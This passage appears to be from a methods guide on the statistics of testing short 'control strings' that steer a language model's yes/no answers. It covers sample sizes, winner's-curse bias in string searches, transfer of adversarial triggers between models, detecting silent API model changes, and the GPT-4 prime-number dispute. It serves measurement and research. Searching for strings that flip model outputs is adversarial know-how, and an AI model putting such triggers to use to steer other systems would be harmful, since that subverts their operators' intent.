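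| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.024 | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 100 | 40,000 | 0.022 | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.017 | 4.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.014 | 3.9 points |

Going from one completion per prompt to ten nearly halves the standard error. Going from ten to 100 hardly changes it, because σ_B²/n alone gives a standard error of 0.021. Doubling the number of prompts at ten completions each helps more than going to 100, and takes a fifth as many completions.

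For a fixed total of 4,000 completions, the most precise design samples 2,000 different prompts once in each condition. But good prompts take time to write and check, and a single completion gives little information about any one prompt. If a new prompt takes as many resources as c pairs of completions, the best number of pairs per prompt, K, is √(c × σ_W²/σ_B²). In this example, K = 10 is best if a prompt takes about as many resources as 30 pairs.

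The average doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. A σ_B² of 0.09 means that the true effects have a standard deviation of 30 points. If they followed a bell curve centered on 13 points, the string would make "Yes" less likely on about a third of the prompts. A plot of the effects for individual prompts is therefore worth including with the average, though some of its spread will come from sampling noise.

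The standard error also depends on which prompts the claim is about. If the experimenter cares only about these 200 questions, the first term drops out and the standard error is 0.012. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Someone who repeats an experiment on the same questions and reports the spread of the results has measured only prediction noise, which is a mistake if the claim is also about other questions.

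Wang found that, in comparisons between models at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, as it is in the worked example. When it is larger, averaging several answers per question can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the relative size of the two kinds of noise may differ for yes/no steering.

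### Error bars for related prompts and small samples

The variance formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain several versions of one question. Parikh's prompts, for example, covered only 20 decisions. Suppose the 200 prompts in the worked example are 20 questions with ten wordings each, and the true effects on two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The first term of the variance becomes 5.5 times as large, and the standard error rises from 0.024 to 0.051.

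The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group of related prompts. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage, and almost twice the ordinary one for maths questions that appear in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases instead of individual prompts. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

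In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using Miller's intervals for small test sets. The intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that an average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The intervals did worse with fewer questions, and clustered standard errors did not fix the problem.

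The CLT interval fails most clearly when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model says "Yes" in none of 20 completions, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though a "Yes" were impossible. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate, runs from 0% to 16%. For paired comparisons on small sets, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers.

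Bowyer and colleagues agree that the CLT works well with thousands of questions but decline to name a cut-off. Their simulations also used a single right-or-wrong result for each question, while the design here averages K completions before taking the difference. The simple interval is probably good enough with 200 unrelated prompts and effects spread across many of them, but probably not with 20 prompts or a string that works on only a handful of questions.

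An experiment that includes a comparison string has three conditions instead of two. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to any number of models with a single statistical model that treats the questions as random effects. The same method works for several prompt conditions, but testing many candidate strings also requires correcting for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the paired and clustered calculations.

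### Run-to-run variation at temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated sampling, unless the experiment is about behaviour at temperature zero. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of questions. The average score at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that probability is above one half and always fails otherwise, so the average rises to 75%. The variance between questions becomes about five times as large.

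Temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "butter" with probability 0.500 or "eggs" with probability 0.499, and their logits differ by only 0.002. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly, and a tiny change is enough to reverse the choice. Thinking Machines Lab, whose explanation the paper summarises, identifies batching as a main cause. A provider processes several users' requests together, and the batch size can affect the calculation for each request.

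Test scores sometimes vary widely between repeated runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages at temperature zero. Special software can make a model's outputs identical from run to run, though it has some drawbacks, and users of a hosted model usually can't control whether it is used.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of graphics processor and different batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A control string also changes P(Yes) the most in that middle range, so results are likely to be least stable between runs for the prompts that a string affects most.

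An experiment on a string doesn't need every reply to be reproducible. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about software built on language models, where the main question is whether the variation changes anything that matters to the process. In this experiment, what matters is the yes rate. If the experimenter sends requests with and without the string in random order, small numerical differences mostly add noise to both conditions. But if all the requests with the string go out on Monday and all the plain ones on Tuesday, a difference between the days could look like an effect of the string.

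Repeating the prompts without the control string is especially important when counting flips under greedy decoding. If 3% of answers change to "Yes" between two identical runs, a string that flips 4% has almost no effect beyond that normal variation.

### How many samples show that an answer is possible?

The rate difference measures how often a string works. Cheng and colleagues' *GenCtrl*, from January 2026, includes a sample-size rule for a different question, which is whether an output can occur at all. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and the experimenter wants to see every outcome that has a probability of at least p. The chance that m independent samples all miss one such outcome is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the number of samples has to satisfy

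m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. For "Yes" and "No", with p and δ both 0.05, the formula gives 71.9, which rounds up to 72. The number grows slowly with N, and 100 outcomes require only 149 samples. (An example in the paper's appendix, with eight outcomes and p = 0.001, gives 2,204 samples, but the formula gives about 5,070.)

With 72 samples, there is at least a 95% chance that every answer with a probability of 5% or more will appear at least once. If "Yes" never appears, the experimenter can be fairly confident that its probability is below 5%. The rule does not depend on how the model works. In a check on Gemma3-4B's formality scores, the rule required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough.

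The rule doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the yes rate. With 72 samples and a true rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 12 points on each side. One "Yes" also doesn't show that the probability of "Yes" is at least 5%, since an answer with a probability of 1% has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 72 samples. The rule can't show that a string had any effect, because a model that ignored its prompt and answered at random would easily produce both answers.

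Cheng and colleagues' experiments with image generators show how large this last gap can be. When they asked for images with a given colour saturation, two of the models produced the whole range of saturations, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

A model can also be highly accurate on average without counting as controllable. In another experiment, the researchers asked language models for an even or odd number, allowing up to five turns of conversation and putting replies with no readable integer in a separate category. Qwen3-4B gave the right kind of number every time, and both outcomes were controllable. SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate on average but did not count as controllable. Gemma3-4B did not count as controllable either. The estimate keeps an outcome only if it appears from every conversation opening in the sample, so a single opening where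 it never appears can rule out an outcome that the model usually produces on request.

Claims about many openings also require far more than 72 samples. Cheng and colleagues add a second rule for the number of openings, k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α). Here α is the share of openings that may fail, ε is the allowed error in the estimated set of outcomes, and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding that error. They set α to 0.1 and ε to 0.05 and aim for 95% confidence overall. For two outcomes, about 62 openings with 170 samples each would meet both rules, for a total of around 10,500 samples. Each opening needs 170 samples instead of 72 because the results for all 62 openings must be right at the same time.

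The guarantee's main limitation for control strings is that it applies only to the mix of inputs the experimenter samples from. If one in 10,000 random strings makes a model say "Yes", a test of 72 random strings will include no such string more than 99% of the time.

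## How can a real effect be told from a lucky search result?

A search tests many strings and keeps the one with the highest score. Some of that score is usually luck, even when the string has a real effect. A large enough search will find a high score among strings that do nothing.

Suppose an experimenter tries 1,000 strings, once each on the same 50 prompts, and none of them changes the model's 50% chance of answering "Yes". Most strings will get around 25 "Yes" answers, but the best one will typically get 36 or 37, a yes rate of about 73%. A single string has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of getting 37 or more, so that result would normally count as strong evidence of an effect. Among 1,000 strings, however, there is a 37% chance that at least one reaches that count.

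### How large is the bias?

If all the strings are equally useless, the best of K scores is on average κ standard deviations too high, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.03 for 4 strings, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. In the example, the standard deviation of a string's yes rate is 7.1 points, so the bias is 3.24 × 7.1, or 23 points. Testing 10,000 strings would raise κ only to 3.85. The number of prompts matters more, and with 500 prompts the best of 1,000 useless strings would have a measured yes rate of about 57%.

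The bias doesn't disappear when some strings work. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this case. If the strings' true effects have a standard deviation of s and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e, the winner's score is too high by

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

on average. With 1,000 strings, an s of 5 points and an e of 7.1, the winner appears to be 28 points better than the average string but is really about 9 points better.

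Hu and Tang also measured the bias in programs that improve prompts. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. The program used the same selection questions in every round. With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 held-out questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

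The prompt optimizer GEPA also produced inflated scores. When sorting bank customers' queries by topic, its score on 16 validation questions rose by 18.8 points, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. On another task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the validation score rose by 38.8 points and held-out accuracy by 19.2, so an inflated score can still reflect a large real effect. These experiments measured accuracy, not steering, but any search for a control string includes the same selection step.

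### Why fresh completions are not enough

Rerunning the winning string on the same 50 prompts may not remove all of the bias. It does in the first example, because the new completions are "Yes" half the time. But a real string with no average effect may still push some questions toward "Yes" and others toward "No", and a search tends to pick strings whose pushes happen to suit the prompts it used. New completions on those prompts would still overstate the string's effect.

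Suppose each string's effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points but average zero across all prompts of that kind. The best of 1,000 such strings would show roughly these yes rates:

| Completions per prompt in the search | In the search | Fresh completions, same prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 57% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 59% | 50% |

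More completions per prompt reduce the bias, but nearly all of the remaining bias comes from the choice of prompts. Rerunning the same prompts can't reveal it. Under greedy decoding, a rerun repeats the search result, apart from small numerical differences.

Held-out prompts solve the problem only if the experimenter picks the string before looking at them. If 20 finalist strings with no effect were each tested on 200 held-out prompts, again with a 50% chance of "Yes", the best one would get "Yes" about 57% of the time. This is why Batorski and colleagues used one set of questions to search, a second to pick the winner and a third to measure its effect.

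In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to evaluate a whole shortlist. The experimenter freezes the shortlist, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. They use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the result, then average the results over many splits. This average estimates how well the method of choosing from the shortlist works on new questions, rather than the score of the candidate that happened to win.

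Checking a search result on even a few dozen new questions can make the reported gain much more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 questions that the program had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred questions.

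### One string or any of fifty?

Suppose each of 50 strings flips 5% of prompts to "Yes", independently of the others. The chance that all 50 fail on a given prompt is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so at least one works on 92% of prompts. But someone who has to choose one string before seeing the prompt will succeed only 5% of the time.

The 92% also depends on the strings working on different prompts. If all 50 flip the same prompts, the combined rate is 5%. An experimenter should therefore report each string's success rate as well as the combined rate. Bhargava and colleagues' 97% is a combined rate, since their program could use a different string for each text.

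Random sampling alone can make a string appear to work. If the plain prompt gets a "Yes" 5% of the time, 50 completions will include at least one "Yes" 92% of the time. So a fair baseline for "at least one of 50 strings worked" is 50 completions of the plain prompt, not one.

### Comparison strings

A string can have a real effect on held-out prompts for an uninteresting reason, such as making the prompt longer. Each comparison below tests a different explanation.

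| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No string | The model would have given the target anyway. |
| Random tokens of equal length | Any gibberish in that place has the same effect. |
| An ordinary phrase of similar length, such as "on a quiet afternoon" | Any extra words in that place have the same effect. |
| The same string elsewhere in the prompt | The tokens work wherever they appear. |
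| A plain instruction, such as "answer yes" | The string is stronger than simply asking. |

It is better to compare the searched string with many random strings, say 99, than with one, because a single random string may have an effect of its own. All the strings should be tested on the same held-out prompts. If the searched string is no different from the random ones, it has a 1% chance of ranking first out of 100. The random strings should exclude glitch tokens.

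The choice of comparison can change the explanation of a result. Qwen3.5-27B answered 54% of the GPQA science questions correctly with Batorski and colleagues' readable but irrelevant prompts, compared with at most 41% with the seven general-purpose prompts. It scored 55% with their gibberish prompts, so the gain didn't require readable text. Both kinds of prompt contained a rule for formatting the answer, which may account for much of the gain. Testing that would require a prompt with the formatting rule alone.

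### Testing many strings

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. If a string has no effect, swapping the labels "with string" and "without string" on any prompt shouldn't systematically change the difference.

Suppose eight held-out prompts each get ten completions with the string and ten without. The changes in the number of "Yes" answers are +4, +3, +3, +2, +2, +2, +1 and −1, for a total of +16. Swapping the "with" and "without" labels on a prompt reverses the sign of its change. Of the 256 (2^8) possible combinations of swaps, three give a total of +16 or more and three give −16 or less, so the p-value is 6/256, or 2.3%. With 200 prompts there are too many combinations to list, so a program tries several thousand at random. If some prompts are rewordings of the same question, the program has to swap them as a group.

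The more strings an experimenter tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. If 20 strings have no effect and the tests are independent, a 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 strings would need a p-value below 0.25%. For the 1,000 strings at the start, the threshold would be 0.005%, which takes at least 39 "Yes" answers out of 50, so the typical winner, with 36 or 37, would fail.

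Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. Suppose five strings have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. The smallest passes because it is below 0.05/5, or 0.01, and the next passes because it is below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The third is above 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so it and the remaining strings fail. Two strings pass, compared with one under Bonferroni and four without a correction.

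These corrections assume that the experimenter fixed the list of strings in advance. In an adaptive search, the results for one string determine which strings the program tries next. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best candidate before testing it, or reusing the same questions from round to round, invalidates the usual error rates. The experimenter has to test a string from such a search on prompts that the search did not use.

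### Does the effect carry over to other models?

A string that works on held-out prompts may still depend on the model used in the search. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) reports that strings found by automated search transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. This journal article first appeared as a 2024 preprint titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

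*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports an earlier, more positive result from a search for prompts that people mostly can't read but that lead a model to answer as it would answer a normal prompt. Of 100 such prompts found with the Vicuna model, more than half got the highest rating for faithful answers on each of the other models tested except Claude 3 Haiku. The search started from text by GPT-4, so some useful words may have survived in the final prompts. Deng and colleagues also found that their gibberish strings transferred between RoBERTa and GPT-2, even though RoBERTa fills in blanks and GPT-2 continues text.

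More recent tests with harmless tasks mostly use longer, readable prompts. Their results vary:

| Study | What moved between models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) | System prompts for judging whether one statement follows from another, among 11 models | Accuracy changed by −1.4% on average |
| *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) | Prompts for chess puzzles, in 49 pairs of models | 31 improvements, 16 declines, 2 unchanged |
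| *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) | Worked examples cut down to a minimum, among 6 models | Gemma-2-9B's prompt scored 96.7% on average on the other five models; Qwen-2.5-32B's worked on none |
| *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) | Ten system prompts for varied and original writing | Prompts from a small Qwen3 model improved all six measures on two larger ones |

In the chess tests, 31 of the 47 changes were improvements, only somewhat more than the roughly half expected by chance if transfer made no difference on average. The 49 pairs also share models and prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 49 independent tests. Four models did improve significantly with prompts from other models, but with a 5% threshold for each pair, two or three of 49 tests would pass by luck.

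Transfer seems to work better within a model family. In *One Model, Many Modes*, prompts found on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave Qwen3-1.7B only 64–67% of the diversity gain and 79–83% of the novelty gain produced by prompts found on Qwen3-1.7B itself. The study used one dataset and one search per source model, so a repeat could give quite different percentages.

A prompt's length may also affect how well it transfers. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, a higher temperature led some models to more compressed prompts, of 68 and 93 tokens, which transferred less well. A control string of five or ten tokens is much shorter. Deng and colleagues tested strings that short, which transferred to some extent, but only among much older models.

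A low score on a second model doesn't always mean that a prompt failed to transfer. Batorski and colleagues found a prompt for solving math problems with OLMo-3-7B and tested it on two smaller models. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 38% of the problems with it and 53% with a prompt found for Qwen itself, a clear loss. Llama-3.2-1B solved 36.5% with OLMo's prompt and 38.7% with its own, but it solved 33% to 42% with the general-purpose prompts, so even its own prompt had little or no advantage over them. Any test of transfer therefore needs the second model's baseline, and preferably the result of a separate search on that model.

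Cheng and colleagues found that the effect varied so much between models and tasks that they recommend analysing each case separately. A new release of the same model also needs its own test, since Parikh found that adding "right?" raised agreement in some older models but lowered it in most of their successors.

### When the model changes without notice

A provider can change a model without changing its name, so an experimenter who retests a string later needs to rerun the prompts both with and without it. Suppose a string raises the yes rate from 42% to 55% in March, and in April the same prompts with the string give only 43%. The string's effect has almost disappeared if the plain prompts still give 42%, but if they now give 30%, the string still adds 13 points and the model has become less likely to say "Yes" in general.

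If the difference has also disappeared, the model may have changed in a way that removed the effect, or the first result may have been luck. Repeated requests with a fixed prompt unrelated to the string can help decide between these explanations.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, show that such a check can use very short requests. An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a hosted model, and some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these values. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares values from two periods without requiring an exact match.

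1. Collect N replies from each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest log-probability in that list.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
4. Mix the 2N replies, divide them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again. Repeat many times.
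5. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in March and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.30 in April. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, so S is 0.19. If 4 of 1,000 random divisions give an S of 0.19 or more, the p-value is 0.4%, and the model or the system running it has probably changed.

In tests on deliberately altered open models, this method could detect changes as small as a single training step. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test based on 100 exam questions. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for over four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

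They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The overall rate was 0.86 a year, ranging from none in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models. If changes occur steadily at that overall rate, a three-month experiment has about a one in five chance of encountering at least one.

No provider confirmed any of these changes, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. It requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

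### Detecting a change from the replies alone

*You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that can be used when only text is available: sending a fixed set of prompts at different times and using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the resulting text. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and needs fairly large samples of text from each period.

A method that needs fewer tokens uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Even at temperature zero, the reply can alternate between the two tokens. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. To find border inputs, the researchers sent many one-token prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer.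 They found at least one for about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, in most cases with five border inputs and three replies to each. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Anyone testing a control string on that endpoint after the switch would have been testing a different model under the same name.

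Border inputs also suggest why flips may not transfer between models. Prompts that were border inputs on one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of other prompts of being border inputs on a second endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds when the second endpoint served a different model. So the prompts that are close to a tie on one model seem almost unrelated to those that are close on another. A weak string flips mainly these prompts, so even if it pushes a second model equally hard, it will probably flip different prompts there.

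Researchers testing a control string should send the fixed prompts on a regular schedule from the first day, along with repeats of the plain prompts. If replies to the fixed prompts shift just before the string's effect disappears, that suggests the model changed. It doesn't prove that the change removed the effect. It also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at anything, which was the question in the dispute over versions of GPT-4. If replies to the fixed prompts don't shift and the string fails on both new and old prompts, luck in the first experiment is the more likely explanation.

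## Does a different answer mean a different ability?

A control string may raise or lower a model's test score by changing its answers, but the score alone can't show whether the model has become better or worse at the task. The best-known dispute over this problem concerned two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. The model changed in that case, not the prompt, but the same reasoning applies.

### Five hundred prime numbers

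Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. They told the models to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Some users saw this as proof that GPT-4 had become less useful, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Zou made a narrower claim, telling Fortune (2023) that the main message was that such changes happen and researchers need to keep monitoring the models.

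Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always prints "yes" would score 100% and one that always prints "no" would score 0%. They therefore tried 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than one and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that these were prime too, while the June version almost always answered "composite" for both kinds of number. They concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed, and that all four models (two versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) were equally bad at the task.

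They also looked at the written steps. For the number 19997, the March version listed the 33 odd primes up to 139 and then stated that none of them divides it, without showing any divisions. The answer was right, but a model that always guessed "prime" could have written the same thing.

More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say that models get their capabilities mainly from pre-training, which developers don't repeat because of the cost. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which capabilities show up in the answers. An update is therefore more likely to change behavior than capability, though this general argument isn't evidence about what happened to GPT-4. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that later training data may have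 contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have moved the default from "yes" to "no".

### The revised test

Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August 2023, after this critique, and added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the combined set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and its average reply shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". The drop in accuracy was now 33 percentage points instead of 95, but they still described the March version as reasonable at the task and the June version as poor.

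The two groups chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled evenly from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those are even or end in 5, and only about 5% have no factor below 30, so their sample of 500 should include about 337 that a model could recognize from the last digit and only about 27 that would qualify for Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

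A program that answers "composite" if a number is even or ends in 5, and "prime" otherwise, would get every prime right and about 67% of the composites, for an overall accuracy of 83.7%. The March version scored 84.0%. On an equal mix of primes and the critics' composites, the same program would score 50%.

The errors fit this explanation. In March, GPT-4 answered "prime" for 147 of the 500 composites. Chen and colleagues write that it correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5, such as 16450 and 9175. If it did so throughout, all 147 errors came from the other 163 or so composites, so it was wrong on about 90% of them. Nearly half of those 163 should be multiples of 3, which are easy to spot by adding up the digits, so it must have missed most of these as well. In one error the paper shows, GPT-4 wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

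Chen and colleagues checked the reasoning behind eight randomly chosen answers from March and judged it mostly sound. Seven of the eight answers were correct, but a model with 84% accuracy would be expected to get about seven right however it reached its answers.

The choice of composites can therefore explain nearly all the remaining disagreement. Both groups could have been testing a March model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime". Checking the last digit is a small but real ability, which the critics' test excluded by design. Chen and colleagues released the individual replies, so readers should be able to confirm this by sorting the composites by their smallest factor.

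### Did GPT-4 lose the ability to reason in steps?

The June version gave only an answer, despite the instruction to think step by step. To see how much the steps mattered, Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without that instruction. They did the same for a second task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

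| Task | GPT-4 version | Accuracy, no request for steps | Accuracy, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| | June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers | March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| | June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

When the prompt did not ask for steps, the two versions were fairly close on both tasks, and June was slightly better on happy numbers. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version not writing out its steps.

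The happy-number results also limit the critics' point about fake reasoning. Writing out steps raised the March version's accuracy by 57 points on a task where the answer is a count, which a default guess can't explain. The June version mostly answered "1". About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a program that always printed "1" would have done nearly as well as the June version.

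Whether the June version had lost an ability depends on how accurately it would have answered if it had written out its steps. One could test this by giving the model a worked example to imitate, or by beginning its reply with "Step 1" where the software allows prefilling. If its accuracy then returned to about 84% on both tasks, it still had the ability, and the update had only changed when the model used it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this distinction is little comfort to a user whose usual prompt has stopped working.

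Other results more clearly reflect a change in behavior. On an opinion survey, GPT-4 chose an option for 97.6% of questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. Presumably it could still pick an option from a list. On a medical licensing exam, where a change in willingness to answer matters less, its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%.

### Correct code that failed the test

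The groups also disagreed about code. Chen and colleagues gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, asked for only the code, and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put three backticks before and after its code. Backticks mark a code block in a chat window, but they aren't valid Python.

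Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this penalized the model for trying to be helpful, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The second objection applies only to rejected replies, because the judge ran tests and accepted only programs that passed them. A rejected reply could have been a wrong program or a correct one with backticks around it, and the score didn't distinguish the two.

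In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, while GPT-3.5 passed 46% and 48%. The June GPT-4 therefore solved nine more of the 50 problems than the March one, a small enough difference that it may be partly luck. The original score was still useful because it reflected the June version's failure to follow a plain instruction, which would break any software that ran its replies directly.

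Small details of format affected several other results. When an instruction asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the first letter. GPT-3.5 scored low on primes in March partly because it tended to write "No" first and then work through the steps. The scoring counted the "No" even when the steps led to the right conclusion.

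### Sensitivity and criterion

A yes/no score can change because the model separates true cases from false ones better or worse, or because it says "yes" more or less readily whatever the case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed further to study human judgments, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of true cases that get a "yes", and F the share of false cases that get a "yes". Then

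sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.4%) is about −2. A d′ of zero means true and false cases are equally likely to get a "yes". The value of c is positive when the model is biased towards "no" and negative when it is biased towards "yes".

Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence for "yes" and the model says "yes" when that amount passes a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for true cases and another of the same width for false cases. d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, and c is the distance from their midpoint to the threshold. With greedy decoding, the logit gap can serve as the evidence, and the threshold is zero. A string that adds the same amount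 to every gap shifts both curves equally, so it lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged.

The revised paper gives GPT-4's answers to primes and composites separately, which is enough to calculate both measures. Here, "yes" means GPT-4 answered "prime".

| GPT-4 version | "Yes" on primes (H) | "Yes" on composites (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 488 of 500 (97.6%) | 147 of 500 (29.4%) | 2.52 | −0.72 |
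| June | 12 of 500 (2.4%) | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 0.90 | +2.43 |

(The June version answered "composite" for 98.7% of all the numbers. The paper prints this total as 99.7%, but its components, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.)

The criterion rose by more than three standard deviations, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the default guess had changed. Sensitivity also appears to have fallen, from 2.52 to 0.90, but this result is much less reliable.

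One problem is that z changes very rapidly near 0% and 100%, and the June figure for F rests on a single composite. If GPT-4 had answered "prime" for five composites instead of one, d′ would have been 0.35, and if it had done so for none, d′ would have been infinite. An approximate 95% interval for F runs from 0.04% to 1.1%, which alone allows a d′ between about 0.3 and 1.4. A common correction adds half a "yes" to each count and one case to each total. It keeps d′ finite and gives 0.79 for June, but it doesn't add any information about F.

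The other problem is that the composites weren't all equally difficult, so a single bell curve doesn't describe them well. For example, a model might recognize every composite that is even or ends in 5 but be unable to tell any other composite from a prime. If it answers "prime" by default for 97.6% of the numbers it can't classify, F is about 32% and d′ is 2.45. If that default rate changes to 2.4%, F falls to 0.8% and d′ to 0.44. Measured sensitivity drops by about two, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases.

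Calculating d′ separately for cases of similar difficulty gives a fairer comparison. If we leave out the composites that are even or end in 5, and assume that the March version got all of those right, d′ is roughly 0.7 in March and 0.5 in June. These estimates are rough because 163 is the expected number of remaining composites, not a count, and because the June figure still depends on one answer. They give little reason to think that the June version was any worse at recognizing primes when there was no obvious clue.

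### How a push toward "yes" changes accuracy

A control string can have the same effect on a test score as a change in the model's default. For example, say the logit gap has a standard deviation of 2 and, without a string, averages −1 on true cases and −3 on false ones, which gives a d′ of 1. One string adds 2 to every gap, and another adds 4.

| | No string | +2 points | +4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
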